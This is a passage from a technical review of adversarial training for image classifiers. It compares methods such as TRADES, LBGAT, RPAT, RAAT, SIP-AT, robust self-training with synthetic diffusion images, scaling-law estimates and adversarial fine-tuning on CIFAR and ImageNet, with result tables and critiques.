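They conclude that the method's robustness depends on adjusting $\nu$. The table only partly supports this. Adjusting $\nu$ gave the highest robust accuracies, but a constant weight of 0.1 or 0.2 beat the constrained run with $\rho = 0.5$ on both measures. Most of the improvement over plain adversarial training therefore seems to come from including a clean loss and using noisier attacks rather than from the constraint. Raising the constant weight on the clean loss from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so a lower clean loss in training doesn't reliably improve accuracy on new images.

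The choice of $\rho$ sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes this work, reports that raising $\rho$ lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The formulation is still useful to anyone who must guarantee a certain performance on ordinary inputs, because they can state the requirement directly instead of searching for the right $\beta$.

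### Older corrections to the training target

Three methods from 2020 to 2022 change what the network has to predict, each to correct a different suspected fault.

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary further from a picture than the budget requires, and this excessive margin may put clean pictures of another class on the wrong side. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), from 2022, tries to keep the boundary from moving too far by adding "helper" examples, which are training pictures altered beyond the budget and usually labelled as a different class.

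*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists HAT at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In the paper's own runs with the same architecture, plain adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02%, and TRADES at $\beta = 6$ reached 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's clean accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than theirs, and its robust accuracy was about one point lower. That is a good trade-off, but the figures come from separate experiments, and a TRADES network with a smaller $\beta$ would be a fairer comparison.

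Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the definition of robust error itself. Let $p^*(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true label probabilities for an input, which may be uncertain. Averaged over labels, the loss of Mądry and colleagues amounts to the first of these two expressions, and Pang and colleagues propose the second, which they call the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

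$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big) \qquad\qquad \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

In both, $x'$ ranges over the inputs within the budget around $x$. The first expression rewards a constant prediction throughout that neighbourhood. If the true probability of "cat" rises from 0.2 to 0.8 across it, a network that reports the true probabilities everywhere still has a large robust error, and a flatter, less accurate network can score better. Under SCORE, a network that reports the true probabilities has an error of zero. Pang and colleagues trained a small network on a one-dimensional example with 60,000 points, and it converged almost to the true probabilities with SCORE but not with the usual loss.

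SCORE can't be minimised directly on photographs, because the attack would need to know how the true probabilities change from one input to the next. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a proper distance $\mathcal{D}$, such as the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

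where $C$ is the average of the largest distance between the true probabilities at an input and at any point in its neighbourhood. It doesn't depend on the network. Reducing the usual error therefore lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below $C$, however, the lower limit starts to rise. In a one-dimensional example where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE began to get worse at that point while the usual error was still falling, which Pang and colleagues offer as an explanation of robust overfitting.

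In practice, they train with the squared distance because the plain distance worked poorly. They report that replacing the KL divergence with squared error improved leading methods under AutoAttack, and that with a million synthetic training images their networks reached top ranks on RobustBench. But the loss they minimise still compares every attacked prediction with a single fixed target, so these gains are evidence for squared error more than for the new definition. The definition matters only where true label probabilities change within the budget. A change of 8/255 seldom alters what a person sees in a photograph, so $C$ is probably small for most of CIFAR-10.

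Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT), the method of Cui and colleagues, uses a standard network as a guide. A robust network trained only on labels may confuse a dog with a truck as readily as with a cat, although dogs resemble cats far more. A standard network's output scores for the clean picture contain this information about similar classes. Cui and colleagues train both networks together:

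1. Attack each picture with PGD.
2. Feed the clean picture to the standard network and the attacked picture to the robust one.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between the two sets of output scores.
4. Update the robust network to reduce this difference, and the standard network to reduce it together with its own cross-entropy on the clean picture.

The robust network never receives the label directly. The standard network also adapts during training, so its decision boundary can settle where the robust network can match it. Only the robust network is needed after training. Related methods use a standard or robust teacher in the same way when fine-tuning an existing network.

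With WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, LBGAT reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 1.4 points above Cui and colleagues' plain adversarial training and 3.3 points above TRADES, and its robust accuracy was 4.7 and 0.9 points above them. Using KL divergence instead of squared error lowered clean accuracy to 88.00% and robust accuracy to 56.10%, which fits Pang and colleagues' preference for squared error. On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues also report a 2.44-point gain in robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

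### Letting predictions change gradually

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training does too much to keep predictions constant. They attacked a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far its output scores moved. On average, the scores moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. In standard networks under random noise, by contrast, the scores moved more when the noise changed the prediction.

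Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned the failed pictures too thoroughly, and that it treats the perturbation as noise and so loses information that could have improved the decision boundary. A simpler reading is that a picture close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it, so successful attacks would involve small changes even if the network had not over-learned anything.

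Their remedy, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), lets the scores change, but only at a steady rate along the path from the clean picture $x$ to the attacked picture $x'$. Let $z(x)$ be the output scores and $\tilde{x}$ a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along. RPAT adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda \left\| \frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha} - \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha} \right\|^2$$

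At the default $\alpha = 0.5$, the expression inside the norm is four times the difference between the scores at the midpoint and the average of the scores at the two ends. The penalty therefore discourages curvature in the scores along the attack path, however steeply they change. It adds little computation to training, because the network only has to process two more images for each attacked one.

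*Robust Alignment*, published in April 2026, applies a similar idea to every layer. Wang and colleagues first experimented on pictures near the decision boundary, meaning those that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these pictures raised clean accuracy, and neither weakening nor removing it changed robustness much. Weakening the attack on the other pictures severely reduced robustness. The attack on the boundary pictures may matter little because a network that can't withstand 0.8/255 on a picture has little chance of learning to withstand 8/255.

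Their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), handles each picture as follows:

1. Attack it at the full budget of 8/255 and also at 0.8/255.
2. If the weak attack fools the network, train on the weakly attacked picture. Otherwise, train on the fully attacked one.
3. Make two randomly cropped or flipped versions of the original picture and attack both.
4. Blend the two attacked versions in a random proportion and compute the network's prediction for the blend.
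5. If the network gets the original picture right, penalise the difference between this prediction and the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

The last operation should make the output change linearly with the input. Wang and colleagues prove that it penalises the network's second and higher derivatives, but the proof assumes a perturbation budget approaching zero, so it doesn't strictly apply at 8/255.

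Both papers tested ResNet-18 networks at 8/255 under AutoAttack and give the same figures for their baselines, so their results are easy to compare. One baseline, Consistency-AT, is adversarial training with an added penalty that makes the predictions for two attacked versions of a picture agree. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

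| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| Plain, with RPAT | 83.20% / 48.00% | 58.22% / 24.88% | 47.68% / 17.77% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Consistency-AT, with RPAT | 84.12% / 48.98% | 60.33% / 26.31% | 49.74% / 18.84% |

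RAAT improves on plain adversarial training in every column, but it leads Consistency-AT by at most 0.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, it beat plain adversarial training by only 0.05 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, RAAT's clean accuracy was 0.06 points lower than plain adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy was 0.5 points higher.

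Adding RPAT to Consistency-AT gave the best result on all three datasets. Wang and Liu also added it to TRADES and to MART, a relative of TRADES that emphasises misclassified pictures. Over the twelve combinations of method and dataset, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average and robust accuracy by 0.6, and both rose in nine of the twelve. The worst case was MART on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 0.3. With an $\ell_2$ budget, both accuracies rose in eleven of twelve cases.

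### Sparing salient regions

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, try to keep some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. In their method, SIP-AT, the training attack may not touch the parts of a picture that matter most for recognising it, so the network can go on using fragile patterns there. It works like this:

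1. Mark the salient parts of each training picture. A person can outline them, or a robust network can supply them. In the automatic version, the marked pixel values are the smallest set that accounts for half of the total size of that network's gradient.
2. Attack the picture with PGD as usual.
3. Set the perturbation to zero wherever the picture is marked.
4. Train on the result.

At test time the attacker may change every pixel. Redgrave and Czajka used AutoAttack with four budgets, repeated each experiment five times, and included CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. At 8/255 they found:

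| Network and dataset | Plain: clean / robust | SIP-AT: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.39% / 28.40% | 82.34% / 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 83.85% / 45.52% | 86.07% / 36.50% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.98% / 14.76% | 58.97% / 11.79% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 57.39% / 17.23% | 63.93% / 13.00% |
| ResNet-50, birds, human outlines | 34.63% / 4.59% | 52.28% / 5.04% |
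| ResNet-50, birds, automatic marking | 34.63% / 4.59% | 57.21% / 1.64% |

The baseline in the first row is very weak, which makes the gains in both accuracies look large. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training at the same budget and reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, both higher than SIP-AT's. With the better-trained WideResNet, SIP-AT gained 2.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 9.0 points of robustness. In the TRADES experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1 gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.5 points of robustness, so lowering $\beta$ seems to lose less robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained.

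On the bird photographs, human outlines preserved robustness better than automatic marking did. But friendly adversarial training, which trains on attacks only just strong enough to fool the network, still scored higher on both measures, at 53.19% and 5.60%.

SIP-AT looks better at small budgets. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it beat plain adversarial training at 1/255, by 81.26% to 80.07%, and roughly equalled it at 2/255. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter more because people can notice large perturbations. The 330 people they surveyed identified more than 80% of the bird pictures altered at 8/255 and missed nearly all of those altered at 1/255. That may be a good reason to defend against a smaller budget, but then the baseline should also be trained for that budget, and all of these networks were trained at 8/255.

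### Which changes move the trade-off curve

Redgrave and Czajka's results mostly lie below the curve of accuracy against robustness that ordinary methods reach. TRADES and the limit $\rho$ set where a network falls on that curve. How the other methods compare depends heavily on the attack used to measure robustness. In Wang and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, MART was 2.4 points more robust than plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but 0.04 points less robust under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. A method can therefore seem to trade accuracy for robustness when it has only lost accuracy.

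This makes the CIFAR-10 results for LBGAT and DALE provisional, since both rely on 20-step PGD. The evidence for LBGAT is stronger. Its clean accuracy is close to that of TRADES with $\beta = 1$, and its robust accuracy is 8.4 points higher. AutoAttack would have to remove nearly all of that lead to return LBGAT to the TRADES curve, and LBGAT's gain on CIFAR-100 persisted under AutoAttack.

The scores papers use to measure the trade-off can also mislead. The RPAT and RAAT papers rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, or by their harmonic mean. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raised the average from 66.2% to 66.7% with the same method, so a higher average doesn't show that the trade-off curve has moved. A rise in both accuracies is better evidence, and RPAT achieves this more often and by larger margins than RAAT.

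Wang and Liu's most useful test adds RPAT to ReBAT, a strong recent method that rebalances the network's training against the attacker and averages the weights from many training steps. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, adding RPAT raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. No adaptive attack has confirmed this result, but RPAT changes nothing at test time, and gradient attacks should, if anything, work better on a network whose scores change steadily along the attack path. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network of this design reached 95.29% clean accuracy with standard training, so RPAT recovered about 1.5 points of a ten-point gap.

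## More training data and larger networks

Extra training images have recovered far more clean accuracy than RPAT did. Between 2020 and 2023, the clean accuracy of robust WideResNet-70-16 networks on CIFAR-10 rose by eight points and their robust accuracy by more than thirteen, mostly because of synthetic training images. This suggests that robust networks lose accuracy partly because they have too few training examples.

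### How correct examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) work out this explanation mathematically in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled training images grows, and they suggest that it would vanish with unlimited data. But unlimited data would not help in the artificial tasks of Tsipras and colleagues and of Nakkiran.

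Adversarial examples with correct labels can do harm because many functions fit a small training set, and the training method determines which one is learned. Raghunathan and colleagues study linear regression with a method that finds the smallest weights, by Euclidean norm, that fit all the data. To fill in their three-feature example with numbers, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_3$, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the second feature is irrelevant.

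1. The training set holds one example, (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1).
2. Add an altered version, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the smallest way to do that is to split the sum evenly, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).
3. The first weight has moved towards its true value, but the second has moved away from it.

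Whether this helps depends on how much the features vary. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean squares $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the mean squared error on clean inputs was 1 before the extra example and is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$ after it. A correct example has nearly tripled the clean error, even though the true weights fit both examples perfectly. For true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, the extra example does harm exactly when

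$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

which here is 10 > 3. If the two features varied equally, the condition could never hold.

The general theorem splits the true weights that the original data leave undetermined into a part $v$, which the altered examples reveal, and a part $w$, which stays unknown. With $\Sigma$ as the matrix of average products of the features,

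$$\text{clean error before} - \text{clean error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The second can be negative, because learning $v$ can increase the error when combined with what remains unknown. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. Once the examples span every direction, $w$ is zero and the harm disappears, so enough data removes the trade-off.

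Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect with smooth curves. In their example, the true function is a staircase, and a straight line through a few training points follows its overall slope well. Adding altered copies of those points forces the curve to be flat around each one, and the smoothest curve that fits them all has large errors where training points are rare.

### Robust self-training

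The learner in the linear example went wrong because it had no way of knowing that the second feature varies more than the first. Inputs without labels would have revealed this. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, makes use of them:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with one loss for clean pictures and another for attacked ones.

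In the linear example, the new learner must fit the labelled data and give the same output before and after the alteration. Within those constraints, it keeps its predictions on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the standard learner's. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the clean error is 0.09, well below both earlier figures. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard learner, and its robust error equals its clean error.

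Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
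| Plain, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both accuracies rose for both methods. The standard network also benefits from the unlabelled pictures, so the 91.8% should be compared with its 96.4%. The accuracy gap fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. Another method used the same pictures but had no clean loss on them, only a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. It reached 83.2% clean accuracy, so the standard network's predictions seem to matter as well as the pictures.

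### One design with more and more pictures

Suitable real photographs run out, so later work turned to diffusion models, which are networks that generate pictures by removing noise step by step. RobustBench lists several WideResNet-70-16 networks that differ in their added training pictures:

| Added pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic, older generator | 88.54% | 64.20% |
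| 100 million synthetic, older generator | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| real photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |

The training changed in other ways too. The network with 1 million synthetic pictures also used CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists its training length as 800 epochs, against 2,000 for the network with 50 million. An epoch here means 50,000 pictures, real or synthetic, which is the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Some of the improvement between the two networks therefore comes from longer training.

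The networks trained on 50 million and 100 million synthetic images had the same training length and batch size, which makes them easier to compare. The 50-million-image network used a newer generator and was about 4.5 points better on both measures, so the generator probably matters more than the number of images once there are tens of millions. With the older generator, going from 1 million to 100 million images raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, despite the longer training.

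Network size affected clean accuracy less than training data did. A WideResNet-28-10, which has about a seventh of the parameters of a WideResNet-70-16, reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy when trained on the same 100 million images. A ResNet-18 variant trained on those images reached 87.35% and 58.50%. The ResNet-18 variant has less than a twentieth of the WideResNet-70-16's parameters, yet it beat a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone on both measures, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the larger network's lower accuracy.

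Bunzel uses 95.34% as a proxy for the accuracy of a standard WideResNet-70-16. Measured against that figure, the accuracy gap between standard and adversarially trained networks shrank from 10.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The comparison is inexact because the proxy figure comes from a smaller network trained without synthetic images.

### What the generator adds

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out that the recipe with the newer generator uses no additional real data to train that generator. All 50 million pictures therefore derive from CIFAR-10's own training photographs. The generator can supply plausible pictures that lie between those photographs, much as the unlabelled inputs did in the linear example, but it can't supply facts about cats or ships that the photographs lack. A network is also much less able to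 memorise 50 million pictures than 50,000. Synthetic pictures are in this sense a different way of using the same data, though they require much more computation.

Real photographs carry new information. In one 2021 paper, the network trained with real photographs had 3.7 points more clean accuracy than the one trained with 1 million synthetic pictures. Training with pictures from the newer generator has since given better results than either.

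Huang and colleagues also use the generator's internal activations. For each training picture, they feed a slightly noisy copy to the frozen diffusion model and record the activations in its middle layers. They then penalise the classifier if its representation of the attacked picture, passed through a small extra network, points in a different direction from those activations. Adding this penalty to training with synthetic pictures raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two uses of the generator seem to help in different ways, as synthetic pictures led the classifier to low-rank representations that generalise well, while the penalty led it to spread robust features over more dimensions.

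### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, measures how far this approach can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures from generators at seven levels of quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. For $N$ parameters, $D$ training pictures and an FID of $F$, they fitted

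$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test pictures with $\beta = 5$. Larger networks reduce the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither affects the third, which only better pictures can lower. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

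The formula was accurate for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also does well on their best network, the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench. That network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images drawn from a pool of 300 million, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. With $F$ = 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of about 74%. AutoAttack measured 73.71%, and PGD accuracy tends to be about a point higher.

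With an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect pictures, the formula reaches its floor of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With pictures of today's quality, the limit is about 84%. Progress towards either limit is slow. By the same formula, doubling the leading network's parameters would add 0.7 points, and doubling its training pictures would add 0.8. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used. Extrapolating this far is uncertain, and an alternative formula that they fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52, which lowers the limit for perfect pictures from about 90% to about 87%.

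The law doesn't predict clean accuracy separately, because the TRADES loss combines clean and attacked performance. The leading network had more parameters than the WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images, and it was trained on six times as many different images. Its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher, while its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher.

The law also implies that the WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this with a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. With the same amount of computation, it reached 93.11% clean accuracy, 0.1 points lower than the larger network, and 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher. Another of their networks, trained without any real photographs, still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

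### Attacked pictures that no longer match their labels

The ceiling may exist because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked pictures and gave their confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

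The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

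The more common figure of about 10% comes from the people's average accuracy. They classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly. If they had classified all the other attacked pictures in the full set correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. But they classified just under 90% of the unaltered versions correctly, so roughly a third of their errors would probably have occurred without any attack, and the close match with the ceiling may be partly luck. The sample was also small and unusual, since it consisted of three researchers from the same team.

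Even the lower figure of 7.3% weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that a classifier without a trade-off must exist because people are both accurate and robust. At 8/255, people don't seem to be both accurate and robust on some pictures. Yang and colleagues found that photographs of different classes are far apart, but an attacked photograph of a horse can still look like a dog without matching any particular photograph of one.

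Invalid pictures could also lower clean accuracy if they appear during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack changed so much that it could be either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label it "horse", which would push the network towards calling some real dogs horses. They suggest removing such pictures from training, but nobody has measured how much accuracy that would recover.

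### Separating data, size and computation

In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-L/2, that beat the leading RobustBench entry on CIFAR-10 in both clean accuracy (95.76%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (74.97%). It has 302 million parameters and trained on only 50 million distinct synthetic images, though for as long as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

A lower $\beta$ in the TRADES loss may account for most of the transformer's advantage in clean accuracy. With $\beta = 5$, Wu and colleagues' smaller ViT-B/2 reached 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, almost the same as the WideResNet-70-16 trained for as long with as many synthetic images. Lowering $\beta$ to 2 raised clean accuracy to 95.21% and robust accuracy to 71.22%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the same change had lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With enough images, a large $\beta$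 may reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness. Wu and colleagues didn't try a lower $\beta$ on a WideResNet, so the benefit may not be specific to transformers.

They did vary data, size and training length one at a time:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2: synthetic share raised from 0 to 90% | 77.16% → 94.40% | 56.85% → 73.77% (PGD) |
| 2,000 epochs: 85 million parameters raised to 302 million | 94.35% → 94.75% | 71.31% → 72.17% |
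| ViT-B/2: 2,000 epochs raised to 6,000 | 94.35% → 94.92% | 71.31% → 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2: 2,000 epochs raised to 10,000 | 94.75% → 95.76% | 72.17% → 74.97% |

The synthetic images made by far the biggest difference, with the network and training length unchanged. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so a WideResNet would gain less than the first row shows. With these images, longer training raised clean accuracy by up to one percentage point, and more than tripling the number of parameters raised it by 0.4 points.

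*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found the opposite order of importance across 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. But these attacks were changes such as random noise, masks and shifts in style, not worst-case perturbations within a budget. The models also differed in design and training method. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data, which is consistent with the importance of image quality on CIFAR-10.

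### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Synthetic images also help on CIFAR-100, but they leave a larger gap. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 60.86% clean and 30.03% robust accuracy without extra images, 63.56% and 34.64% with 1 million synthetic images, and 75.22% and 42.66% with 50 million, the top-ranked result.

The comparison here uses Bunzel's figures for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, because no standard WideResNet-70-16 is available. On CIFAR-100, the standard network reaches 80.75% accuracy and the robust one, trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 72.58%, a gap of 8.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 3.6 points (96.0% against 92.44%), although the robust network had only 20 million synthetic images. CIFAR-100 has just 500 real training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so both the classifier and the generator that produces the synthetic images have less to learn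 from.

Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is higher than the standard WideResNet-28-10's, but it is over eight times as large and was trained with the synthetic pictures. Wu and colleagues didn't train a standard ViT-L/2 on the same data. The best standard network of any design in Bunzel's survey reaches 96.08% clean accuracy.

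On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the leading network in Croce and colleagues' tables is a Swin-L transformer with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. For ResNet-50, the same tables list a standard network with 76.52% clean accuracy and a robust one with 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, a gap of 12.5 points in clean accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten points for transformers. Bunzel's median gap for ImageNet is 7.67 points, which may be too low because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from the original training recipes even where improved ones exist.

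Larger networks do better on ImageNet as well. Across four ConvNeXt networks of increasing size from one 2023 paper, clean accuracy rises from 72.72% to 77.00% and robust accuracy from 49.46% to 57.70%. Standard networks also become more accurate with size, so only part of the 4.3-point rise in clean accuracy narrows the gap with them.

Synthetic images have been tested less thoroughly on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues generated 4 million of them, but started from DINOv3 networks already pretrained on a far larger collection of photographs. Their ImageNet results therefore draw on real data from outside the benchmark, unlike the gains on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and say it still needs to be tested on transformers trained on ImageNet.

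## Adversarial fine-tuning of a network that is already accurate

Adversarial fine-tuning starts with a trained standard network, which already classifies clean pictures well, rather than with random weights. It then trains the network further on attacked pictures to try to make it robust. Researchers can compare the network before and after to see what it lost, and try to prevent that loss by limiting what can change during fine-tuning.

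### Accurate starting weights are not enough

In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) first tried adversarial fine-tuning without a constraint. They started with a standard WideResNet-34-10 that had 95.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255, it had 87.54% clean accuracy and 48.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained from random weights, has 87.14% and 44.04%. Starting from an accurate network may have helped robustness, but clean accuracy ended only 0.4 percentage points higher.

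This result also bears on Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that a fully converged clean network is a bad starting point. They based that conclusion on runs that switched to adversarial training late, when the learning rate was low. Suzuki and colleagues ended standard training at a learning rate of 0.001 but raised it to 0.025 for fine-tuning, and their converged network did no worse than one trained adversarially from the start.

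### Keeping representations close to the originals

Suzuki and colleagues' full method, ARREST, tries to keep the network's representation of each clean picture close to the original one. The representation here is the set of activations just before the final pooling and classification. ARREST works like this:

1. Make two copies of the standard network. Freeze one and train the other.
2. Feed each clean picture to both copies and measure the angle between their representations.
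3. If the angle is above a threshold, such as 30°, add random noise of up to 8/255 to the picture. Otherwise, attack the picture with PGD.
4. Update the trained copy to classify the altered picture correctly, with a penalty if its representation points in a different direction from the frozen copy's representation of the clean picture.

If $h$ is the representation in the trained copy, $h_0$ the one in the frozen copy and $\Delta$ the noise or the attack, the loss is

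$$L(\theta, x+\Delta, y) + 50\left(1 - \frac{|h(x+\Delta)\cdot h_0(x)|}{\|h(x+\Delta)\|\,\|h_0(x)\|}\right)$$

Suzuki and colleagues call the third operation noisy replay and use it only in the first ten epochs, to limit the loss of robustness. Replaying unaltered pictures instead kept clean accuracy high, but the network gained no robustness at all. They tested the penalty and the replay separately on the WideResNet:

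| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 87.54% | 48.74% | 0.753 |
| With the penalty | 88.52% | 50.20% | 0.894 |
| With noisy replay | 88.94% | 48.63% | 0.764 |
| With both (ARREST) | 90.24% | 50.20% | 0.901 |

The last column is the average cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and original networks' representations of clean test images. Combining the penalty with replay raised both clean and robust accuracy, and the pattern was the same for a ResNet-18, with smaller gains. Penalising changes in the network's output scores instead of its representation gave 87.45% clean accuracy, no better than unconstrained fine-tuning.

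The similarity figures explain less than they seem to. Replay raised clean accuracy more than the penalty did but hardly changed the similarity. It may help simply because the network sees some clean pictures. Suzuki and colleagues also report a similarity of only 0.255 for a network trained adversarially from scratch, and attribute it to differences between clean and attacked pictures. But two standard networks with different random starts would also have dissimilar activations, because nothing makes the same neuron represent the same pattern in both.

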